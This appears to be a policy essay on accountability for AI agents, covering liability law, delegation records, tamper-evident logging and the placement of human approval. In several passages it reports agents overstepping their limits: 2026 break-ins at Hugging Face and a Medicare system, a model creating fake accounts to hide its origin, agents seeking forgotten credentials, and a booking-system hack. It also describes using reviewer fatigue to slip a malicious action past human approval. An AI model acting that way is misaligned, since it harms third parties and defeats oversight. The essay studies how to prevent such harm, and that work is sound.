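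Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to have time for these decisions, because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They use this example to explain why institutions that make predictions about people still mostly use decades-old statistical methods.

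The paper argues that markets and regulation will keep adopters careful, because badly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense, and regulators can make companies bear the cost of accidents they might otherwise push onto other people. It leaves out military AI, so the strike on Minab isn't evidence for or against its argument.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of AI adoption, however cautious hospitals are. Its examples include the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an untested update and soon returned to service, and a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

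When a hospital buys a sepsis tool, its medical director decides to deploy it after many meetings, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without the hospital making any such decision. Slow institutional adoption then offers no protection, though the doctor still judges each case and chooses the treatment. An employee who connects an unapproved agent to a company's systems could remove both the institution's decision and the human judgment in each case.

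The AI Futures Project also doubts that control will be enough without alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Its members accept that limits and monitoring can give people more time while AI is close to human level. But they compare using such measures against a much more capable system to using ordinary web security against a national spy agency. If they are right, such a system could find a way around even a well-informed choice of permissions.

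In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's slow effect on jobs but thinks some of its risks are unknown even to its developers. A company can't have weighed those risks when it decided to release a model. Replying to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting releases would gain at most a few months. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience can help even if nobody foresaw what a particular model would do.

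Kapoor and Narayanan changed part of their position after the break-ins of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The second concession is significant because their original essay located AI's risks mainly in deployment, where slow adoption helps, but a test inside an AI company can harm outsiders before any customer has adopted the system.

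They still believe known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, although they don't consider control a solved problem. They also think the incidents support their view that danger grows gradually, because agents' misbehaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. That is only partly reassuring, because Claude's transcripts recorded its break-ins openly and Anthropic still took months to read them.

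### Three questions about an earlier choice

Whether an earlier choice could have served as a check on a particular harm depends on three questions:

- Could the person choosing foresee this kind of harm? They don't need to predict the exact event, only something like the deletion that the shop's password made possible.
- Could they afford to refuse? A choice is a poor check if saying no would cost someone their job or put a company out of business.
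- Could they reverse the choice in time? That requires noticing the problem, having the authority to act and doing so while acting still helps.

Foresight and the freedom to refuse are close to Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility. Reversal matters as well because a permission or a default setting keeps having effects every day that it stays in place. Suppose it governs *n* actions a day, a share *p* of them harmful, and people take *T* days to notice and reverse it. It then lets through

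$$npT$$

harmful actions. With a million actions a day, one in 100,000 of them harmful, that means 30 harmful actions if people react within three days. It means 830 if they take 83 days, the time between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's first warning. Quick reversal can therefore make up for poor foresight as long as each harm is small, but it does little good if the first harmful action is catastrophic.

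### A default setting

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, so the company and each user who left it on arguably both chose it.

Anthropic could foresee much of the harm because it had measured the classifier's misses and examined their causes. It could also realistically have kept the old default, since OpenAI's Codex was still sending approval requests to users by default that May. And it can change the default again with a software update. So for the kinds of harm it had tested, Anthropic had a real opportunity to say no. Keeping the old default might even have been the worse choice, given how rarely people refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

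A new user is in a much weaker position. Changing the setting is easy, but the user then has to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Most new users won't have read about the classifier's error rates, so they can foresee little of what might go wrong. They can switch modes after an accident, but that won't restore deleted orders. Leaving the default on is a human choice, but it hardly counts as a check.

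The same setting can be a better check when an administrator uses it to prevent a kind of harm they have foreseen. For example, they might read the documentation and turn auto mode off for the one team that can alter production data.

### Competitive pressure

Competition mostly affects whether people can refuse to deploy without losing too much. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the safety leader. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these differences in market success.

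In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that Uber hadn't designed its driving software to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while that software was driving. It had also reduced the staff in each test car from two to one.

Uber's managers could have foreseen the danger, because psychologists had known about complacency for decades. Refusing would have meant paying for a second employee in every car and testing more slowly, which could have let rivals get ahead. But Waymo took a more cautious route and did better, so refusing was possible despite the pressure. The managers could also have reversed their decisions at any time, but they suspended testing only after the crash. These decisions therefore gave them a real chance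 to prevent Herzberg's death.

A handful of companies isn't enough evidence that markets generally reward caution, and it probably helped that a crash is easy to trace to a particular car. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors toward feeds that rely more on recommendations. Researchers still dispute how much harm such feeds do, which makes it hard to hold a company responsible. A competitor's manager who refused to follow TikTok would have risked losing users right away to avoid a harm that nobody could clearly attribute to the company.

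AI agents may resemble both cars and social media feeds. An agent deleting a database is like a car crashing, but the harm from thousands of slightly flawed code changes may be more like the harm from a social media feed.

### Blame for the wrong person, or for nobody

After Herzberg's death, prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the car, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

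In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish defined a *moral crumple zone* as the human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to relying on it, suddenly had to fly the plane in confusing conditions. A developer who approves a harmful command after hundreds of harmless ones could be blamed in much the same way.

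The main objection to applying this idea is that the nearest person sometimes did have control. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and investigators thought she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention. Calling her a crumple zone risks excusing her carelessness. The concept doesn't settle how much blame she deserves, and is more useful as a reminder to ask who designed her job.

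According to a policy brief by the think tank interface, British legislation on automated vehicles protects users from blame when they have no effective control over the car, and makes the manufacturer or software developer answer for how it drives. The brief proposes classifying AI agents by their autonomy so that courts and insurers can assign responsibility in a similar way.

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its manufacturer and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. Neither is then fully responsible, which leaves what Matthias called a *responsibility gap*. Most of today's agents don't retrain themselves as they work, but the problem remains. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes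 AI as producing outcomes that its developers and deployers can't fully anticipate.

Critics of Matthias object that people who knowingly release an unpredictable machine are responsible for taking that risk, just as someone who keeps a tiger is responsible for what it does. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that the technology doesn't make a responsibility gap inevitable, because whether one appears depends on how people choose to hold one another to account. The objection about risk works well for OpenAI's hacking tests, since anyone who runs an unguarded model in such a test knows that it will try to break into something. It is less convincing for the Medicare break-in, at least when applied to whoever wrote the harmless request. And if a hundred people each took a small and fairly reasonable risk, their combined blame may still seem too little for a serious harm.

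Assigning blame correctly is also different from preventing harm. Even if a court had divided the blame for Herzberg's death perfectly among Vasquez, her managers and the engineers, Herzberg would still have died. A sandbox that blocks a harmful command prevents the harm, so there is nobody to blame. Blame and having to pay damages help prevent harm mainly when people expect them and choose more carefully as a result.

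### What the law can change

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies principal-agent theory to AI agents. This is the economic study of what happens when one party delegates work to another and can't fully observe it. An employer can motivate a worker with pay or the threat of dismissal, but nobody can sue an AI agent or dock its wages, so legal incentives have to apply to the people who build and deploy it.

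Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, while product liability can make a seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful (Institute for Law & AI, *Insuring emerging risks*, 2025). According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute about agents is which approach to follow: whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause, or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

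Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. California has therefore adopted the view, at least in court, that an AI's autonomy shouldn't be used to obscure human choices. Defendants aren't automatically liable, because they can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

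Axios describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person. In California, neither the man nor the agent's developer could have escaped liability by saying the agent acted on its own. But to win a negligence claim, the person who lost their place would have to show that the man or the developer had been careless, and few people would sue over a place in a fitness class.

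The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the 2026 break-ins fit that description. Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person needs to show that the system was defective but not that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its causal link to the damage. A maker that still controls the software through updates can be liable for defects that appear after the sale.

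However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury or the loss of personal property or data. So the online shop couldn't use it to recover anything for its erased orders, and Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI.

Liability probably does the most to make it financially possible for people to refuse a deployment. When one company pays for careful review, its competitors can save money by skipping it, but they save less if every company has to pay for the accidents it causes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that industries such as mining and meatpacking once competed by neglecting safety, and argue that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs. Liability also gives companies a reason to test for unfamiliar harms and to make their decisions easier to reverse.

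### Where liability fails

Suppose a precaution costs a company $150,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 2% to 1%. On average it prevents $500,000 of harm a year, so it is well worth having. What the company itself saves in expected damages is

$$\Delta p \times q \times \min(sL, A)$$

Here Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims trace the harm to the company and win, *s* is the company's share of the damages, *L* is the total loss and *A* is the most the company can pay. If victims always trace the harm and win, and the company is solely responsible and can pay the damages in full, the precaution saves it the full $500,000, which gives it a strong financial reason to take the precaution.

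If the company has only $10 million, its expected saving falls to $100,000 and the precaution costs more than it saves. The result is the same if victims win damages after only one accident in five, or if a court divides the damages equally among five companies.

Insurance can help when a company can't pay. The Institute for Law & AI compares mandatory insurance for AI to the car insurance drivers must carry, which guarantees victims a minimum level of protection. Insurers might also charge careless companies more. But no insurer could cover a large enough catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that ordinary damages are therefore inadequate after a near miss, because they cover only the harm that happened, not the much larger harm the company risked. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in such cases. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies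 Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a new corporate offence, which could discourage recklessness even where a company couldn't pay for the harm.

Untraceable harm is harder to deal with, since victims who haven't noticed a break-in, like most of those Anthropic contacted, can't sue over it.

When many people contributed to a harm, as in the shop, each can blame the others. A court may be able to make one of them pay the full damages. This helps the victim, but it can put most of the cost on whoever has the most money, even if someone else could have prevented the harm more easily.

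Dividing the damages by fault avoids that problem but creates a worse incentive. A company that can reduce its share by blaming its users has a reason to ask for their approval more often, even if asking never prevents any harm. The company could use each approval as evidence that the user had agreed to the risk, and the user would take the blame for harm they had little control over.

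## What records would trace an AI action back to a person?

Someone harmed by an AI agent can win damages only by tracing the harm to a person or company, and the shop can fix a bad permission only after working out which one allowed the harm. Most of the technology for keeping the necessary records already exists, but the parts rarely work together. In 2026 there was still no widely used format for a verifiable list of the agents that a person's authority had passed through. Researchers working on agent identity also focus much less on recording what an approver saw before saying yes, although that record would help most in telling whether the approval was a meaningful check or only a nominal one.

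### What a trace has to contain

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records who authorised an action, through which agents, and on what information. For the orders that the shop's agent erased, a full trace would need eight things:

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The developer's staff account | Who gave the task |
| Each agent in the delegation chain | The main agent, then the test-data subagent | Where the task changed on its way down |
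| The permissions passed on | Read and write, test database only, for one hour | Whether an agent exceeded its authority |
| The model version | The exact model and settings behind each agent | Whether other sessions have the same fault |
| The instruction | The developer's request and the message to the subagent | Whether anyone asked for the harm |
| The action | The full command, its target and its result | What happened |
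| What the approver saw | The text of the permission prompt | Whether the harm was visible |
| How long they saw it | Four seconds from display to answer | Whether they could have read it |

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives similar advice about approvals. Companies should log who reviewed an action, when the reviewer received and answered the request, what the operation was and what the reviewer decided. They should also store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences before they notify the reviewer, because an explanation put together after an accident could differ from the one the reviewer had. The log should also record whether the reviewer opened the explanation, since storing it doesn't show that they did.

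Often no person approves an action, because a standing rule or an automated approver lets it through. The trace should then lead to whoever wrote the rule or switched on the approver, and include the version of the rule or approver in force at the time. AWS recommends tying each standing approval to a specific command or resource and making it auditable and revocable.

The US standards agency NIST is considering a project on agent identity that would also track where an agent's prompts and input data came from (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). If hostile text on a web page led the shop's agent to delete the orders, a record containing only the developer's request would point to the wrong person.

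### Telling the agent apart from its user

The simplest way to give an agent access to something is to let it use a person's password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), the body behind a widely used login standard, told NIST that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every audit log. Its members reported that private equity firms had deployed AI assistants this way in email and document systems. If something goes wrong, investigators can't tell whether the employee or the agent did it, so a dishonest employee could blame the agent, and a company could blame an employee for something the agent did.

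A coding agent can cause the same confusion without anyone sharing a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that an agent running on a developer's computer under the developer's account can impersonate the developer and use all of their access.

The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identifier. In a 2024 paper on visibility into AI agents, the governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed combining these identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Chan and others also proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, which people could use to look up information such as the system's past incidents.

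The instance matters because thousands of users may run the same software at once. Heather Flanagan, a digital-identity consultant, reports that engineers at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish an instance from its software (Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). "Claude Code" identifies a product, but the shop needs to know which session, and which subagent within it, erased the orders. Some subagents exist for only a few minutes, so the logs have to keep their identifiers after they end.

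An identifier also needs proof, or any program could use it. Inside a company, a system called SPIFFE can automatically issue each running program a short-lived cryptographic identity document. The company can vouch for the program because it controls the computers. South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that this is less useful to an outsider who can't inspect those computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent instead signs its requests to websites, so a site can check that they came from the agent and not an impostor. But the site may still not know which user sent the agent.

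Some identifiers are not tied to anyone. South describes servers that let any program register itself and receive an identifier, with no link to a real developer or organisation.

### Credentials that name both user and agent

To connect an agent to a person, a credential has to name both. Most proposals build on OAuth, the standard that lets someone allow a calendar app to read their airline bookings without giving the app their airline password. The app receives a token, a small digital pass that states what it may do. An extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another, which could work like this in the shop:

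1. The developer logs in. The shop's authorisation server issues a token that names the developer and allows work on the test database.
2. The main agent starts a subagent. The subagent sends the server a token that carries the developer's authority through the main agent, along with a token that proves its own identity.
3. The server checks whether the shop's rules allow the handoff. If they do, it issues a new token with fewer permissions and a short life.
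4. The subagent presents the new token to the database, which checks it and logs both the developer and the subagent.

The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "developer@shop.example",
  "scope": "test-orders:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-data-subagent-7",
    "act": { "sub": "main-agent-2" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the person whose authority the agent is using. The outer `act` field, called the actor claim, names the agent acting now, and the nested one names the agent that delegated the work. South argues that such credentials would end the practice of logging an agent's request as if the user had made it.

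South, Marro and colleagues (2025) go further in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* and have the user sign the delegation. The user first logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. One token describes the user, and another describes the agent. A third, the delegation token, refers to both and sets the agent's limits and an expiry time. It can also give an address where services log what the agent does. A service checks all three tokens before letting the agent in. The signature is good evidence that the user authorised those limits if the agent can't reach the signing key, but much weaker evidence if the key is stored on the computer where the agent runs.

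### Why the nested names prove little

In the example above, if the database that receives the token trusts the server that issued it, it can trust that the subagent is acting for the developer. It has less reason to trust the name of the main agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier actors are "informational only" under the token exchange standard. The standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path from one exchange to the next.

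This may not matter much within the shop, because the shop runs the server. It matters more when several companies each exchange the token once. A faulty or compromised server could drop an agent from the chain or add one that never took part, and the last company would have no way to tell. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft standard, notes that without signed evidence from each earlier step, the recipient has to trust that the latest issuer preserved the chain. It proposes receipts to supply this evidence.

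The June 2026 version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues, who work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and two other companies, defines six ways to carry the chain. Judging by the names of the six, they appear to differ in whether the chain is verifiable or only declared, and in whether all or only part of it is disclosed.

Subagents often inherit more permissions than they need, so a valid chain of names could still pass on too much authority. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require systems to check the whole chain and confirm that permissions narrow at every step. It also recommends time limits and lets organisations cap the chain's length.

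None of this was in general use by spring 2026. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no widely deployed token format with an explicit, cryptographically verifiable delegation chain. When companies use ordinary OAuth for agents without changing it, according to the paper, the agent either replays the user's token or uses a fixed key with very broad access. NIST and industry bodies see the lack of such a format as an obstacle to companies adopting agents.

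### From code to running software

A delegation token can show who authorised an agent to write code, but the harm may come weeks later, when that code is running under a different account. Tracing the harm back to that person requires separate records about the software.

Programmers store code changes as commits. Each commit contains an author's name, but anyone can type any name into that field. A *signed* commit adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that someone or something with a particular key signed exactly those contents. If the shop's agent uses the developer's key, the signature is valid but doesn't show whether the developer saw the code. If the agent had its own key, the signature would show which of them signed the commit.

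A build system then turns the code into software that can run. Build provenance records which code went in, which system built it and what came out. The in-toto framework provides a format for signed statements about build steps. It identifies each file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets increasingly strict requirements for provenance. At the first build level, provenance only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service has to sign it, and at the third, the service must also make it hard for the people who run builds to forge it.

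Engineers developed these tools mainly to detect tampering, such as an attacker inserting code between review and release. They work well for that, but harmful code that an agent wrote and a model approved can still have a flawless provenance record. To trace the code to a person, a team would also have to record which task produced the commit and which approval or rule let it merge.

### Linked traces and logs that reveal tampering

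Even with good records, someone has to find the ones that belong together. Software teams already do part of this with distributed tracing, using open standards such as OpenTelemetry. The first program to handle a request creates a random trace number and passes it to every program it calls. Each step, called a span, has its own number and usually the number of the step that caused it, so engineers can rebuild the sequence as a tree.

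The same method works for a tree of agents. The developer's request would start the trace, and each subagent's commands would appear beneath the message that started that subagent. The trace normally ends when the request does, but merged code may run long afterward, so someone has to copy the trace number into the commit and the build record to link the code to the request. Many teams also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is fine for finding slow pages, but it could easily omit the run that caused an accident.

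An agent or employee with enough access could also alter the logs. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Let *r*ᵢ be the *i*th record and *H* a function that turns text into a fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers the previous one as well as the new record:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where ‖ means joining the two together. If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. But a person who can rewrite the entire log can also recompute all the fingerprints. The shop would therefore need to send the latest fingerprint to an outside party regularly, say once an hour. A later edit to older records would then produce a mismatch.

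The chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged, and it preserves false records as well as true ones. If an agent logs its own deletion as "cleanup", that description stays in the record. It is safer to have the database and the software around the agent record what happened, and to store the agent's own explanation separately. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, so a log also needs to be stored where the agents can't access it.

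### Tracing a lost order

Suppose merged code, rather than a test command, had caused the harm at the shop. The developer asks the main agent to fix the double tax and "clean up the affected orders". The agent presents a short plan that repeats those words, and the developer approves it after four seconds. The agent then tells a subagent to fix the tax and "remove duplicate voucher orders".

The subagent writes the fix, plus a cleanup job that treats two voucher orders from the same customer on the same day as duplicates. A model reviews and approves the pull request. The tests pass, the code merges automatically, and the job runs that night. It deletes a real order from a customer who had bought two presents, and three weeks later the customer asks where the second one is.

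The shop has to work backward from the missing order. With a plausible set of ordinary records, it might find this:

| Place to look | What the usual record shows | Where the trace breaks | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The shop's software deleted the order at 2:14 a.m. | All of the shop's programs share one account | The job's name and software version, logged with each deletion |
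| Build system | Which commit went into each version | An old build log may be gone | Signed provenance, kept as long as the software runs |
| Commit | The developer's name | The subagent used the developer's account | The subagent's own identifier and key, with the developer named as the source of its authority |
| Review | "Approved" by a bot, then merged automatically | Nobody knows which model reviewed the code or who allowed it to decide | The model version, the exact code it saw, and the author and version of the merge rule |
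| Subagent's task | Perhaps a session file on the developer's laptop | The file may be gone, or nobody can match it to the commit | The task message, the permissions passed on and a shared trace number |
| Developer's approval | "Plan approved" | The plan's text and the time on screen are missing | The text as displayed and the times of display and answer |

Without the repairs, the shop would probably stop at the commit and conclude that the developer wrote a careless cleanup job. With them, it would see that the word "duplicate" first appeared in the main agent's message to the subagent, and that the developer had never seen the rule for deleting orders.

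The full trace also leads to a second person. The developer started the task, but someone else, perhaps the head of engineering, had decided that code which deletes customer records could merge after a model's review. The chain of agents alone wouldn't show this, because that person didn't delegate anything to the subagent. The decision about merging is probably the better one to change, because a rule requiring a person to review deletions would apply to every later task. Telling the developer to read plans more carefully would help only if the plan had mentioned deleting anything.

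Some of the repairs are much easier than others. The shop could give its agents separate accounts and put a task number in every commit without waiting for a new standard. A verifiable chain matters less here because all the agents belong to one company, but it would matter a lot if a contractor's agent had written the job.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Companies began selling identity systems for agents before anyone agreed on how those systems should work together. South named products from Microsoft and Okta that let companies approve and audit agents much as they do employees, but found that different vendors' systems worked together only to a limited extent. Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the environment it runs in, so that another program can't reuse a stolen credential elsewhere.

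The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents and found that most didn't disclose to users or outside services by default that they were AI. Nobody seems to have published a similar count of how many organisations record delegation chains or what their approvers see, so it is hard to say how many could complete the trace above.

NIST's work is still at an early stage. Its February 2026 paper asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November, NIST's cybersecurity centre had released a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments.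 ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.)

The project will first cover agents inside a company, where the company can see both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Starting inside a company is sensible, but the hardest actions to trace cross company boundaries. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls for cross-company settings depend on.

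The break-ins of 2026 prompted separate advice on keeping evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test capable agents, including collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that its operator didn't instruct and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. An organisation that has no record of its instructions to an agent may therefore be unable to tell whether it had such an incident.

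China is taking a more centralised approach. In 2026, its internet regulator issued guidance calling for a registry where people could look up who developed an agent, how it is deployed and what it can do.

### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as the Act's oversight duties.

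Many agents will fall outside the Act's record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A coding agent at an online shop probably isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the shop to keep any of the records in the agent's trace.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It doesn't generally require the logs to name the person who authorised an action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match. That is much closer to the record the shop needs, though it doesn't include how long those people spent checking the match.

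The six-month minimum for keeping records may also be too short. Anthropic took at least that long to find its January 2026 break-in, and a flaw in merged code can stay hidden for years. An organisation could comply with the minimum and still delete the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

### A name at the end of the trace

A complete trace may lead to someone who never read the request. A developer who reads 240 words a minute can read about 16 words in four seconds, so a display time that short can show that they didn't read a long plan. A long display time proves much less, because the developer might have left the plan on screen and walked away.

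Security engineers want records to provide non-repudiation, meaning that a person can't credibly deny having authorised something. NIST warns that approval fatigue undermines this. When someone approves requests out of habit, a signed approval proves who clicked but very little about what they meant to allow. A company could still use it to blame the user, so recording the click without recording what the user was shown may be worse for the user than keeping no record.

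Sometimes no single person is behind an AI action. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a team, whose members may have different permissions. If five colleagues instruct the same agent in a chat channel, the delegation token needs to show whose authority the agent used for each action.

### Harm that has already happened

The records can't prevent the first loss, because the customer's order is already gone by the time anyone follows a trace. They can help the shop find other customers who lost orders, restore those orders from a backup and change the rule.

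Delegation credentials can limit an agent as well as identify it. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "fix the tax bug", from limits on resources, such as "no access to the live database". They recommend enforcing resource limits in a form that ordinary software can check, since a model may misread a restriction written in plain language. A person could write the restriction in words, have a model translate it into a formal rule and then check the result. Such a limit holds even if someone tricks the agent. But it wouldn't have protected the order in the example, because the cleanup job ran later with the shop's own access.

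Records also help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic's transcripts went unread for months. More detailed logging could make this worse. If the earlier tree of 31 agents and 1,240 actions produced all eight kinds of record for every action, one afternoon's work would add almost 10,000 entries. Automated alerts can narrow the search, but they miss some problems.

### Privacy and hidden accounts

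Records that trace an agent's action back to a person can also reveal private facts about that person. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. Ordinary web tracking might show that the traveller visited some airline sites, but a full record of the agent's instructions would reveal the medical condition, the budget and the job search.

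Hardly anyone involved needs all of that information. The airline needs to know that the agent has authority to buy the ticket, but Flanagan points out that it doesn't necessarily need to know who gave that authority. South and colleagues suggest digital credentials that disclose only the facts a service needs, and separate credentials for work and private life. One compromise would be to give the airline a code that only the traveller's identity provider can link to a name, and to require a court order or a serious incident before the provider does so. This protects the traveller's privacy from the airline, but the provider must then guard a valuable collection of private information.

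Tracing an action also depends on the agent using the identity it was given. South warns that agents that operate a web browser directly, as a person would, bypass the controls that companies build into connections between programs. Staufer and colleagues found that some developers had designed their agents to imitate human browsing or get past a site's defences against bots, so in those cases a person chose to hide the agent's origin.

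An agent may also hide its origin without being told to, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its fake accounts in the UK AI Security Institute's test. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may look for forgotten credentials to gain more. If it then used those credentials, its actions could appear in a complete, unaltered log under the name of an employee who left the company years ago.

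## Where should human approval be placed so that it changes outcomes?

Human approval can prevent a harm, whereas tracing it to a person afterward is too late for whoever suffered it. But approval only works if the person approving still has enough attention to notice what is wrong. Every request from an agent uses up some of that attention, so approval probably does the most good at a few points where harm is visible and hard to undo. Automatic limits can cover much of the rest, and people can check a sample of the work afterward.

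### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off for a coding agent. A program called a guard scores each proposed action for risk. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and a person reviews the rest. The reviewer makes no mistakes until they have answered *C* requests, which is their capacity. After that, each further request lowers their reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%:

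$$r(\ell) = \max(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\; \ell - C))$$

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far, and *r* is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action at that point. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would stop every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of those around the 50th, and a fifth of those from the 65th on.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the guard's threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. To find the best setting, Turan tried a range of thresholds on 125 actions, counted both kinds of miss and picked the threshold with the fewest in total:

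| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best shares are so high partly because Turan chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. Nearly all of a coding agent's ordinary actions are harmless, so the best share is presumably much lower in practice.

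An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent only 26% kept the attacker's success rate at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 it did no better than the other guard.

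### The best number of requests in a small case

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. The guard's 20 highest-scoring actions include six of the harmful ones, its top 40 include eight, and its top 60 include nine. If the harmful requests arrive evenly through the day, the expected number that the reviewer stops is the number of harmful requests sent times the reviewer's average reliability:

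| Requests sent | Harmful requests among them | Average reliability | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 94% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 9 | 79% | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 4.4 |

A reviewer who sees 60 requests instead of 40 sees one more harmful action, and stops it 79% of the time. But the reviewer also stops the other eight only 79% of the time, down from 94%, and so on average stops 1.2 fewer of those. Sending the reviewer all 100 requests is worse than sending only 20.

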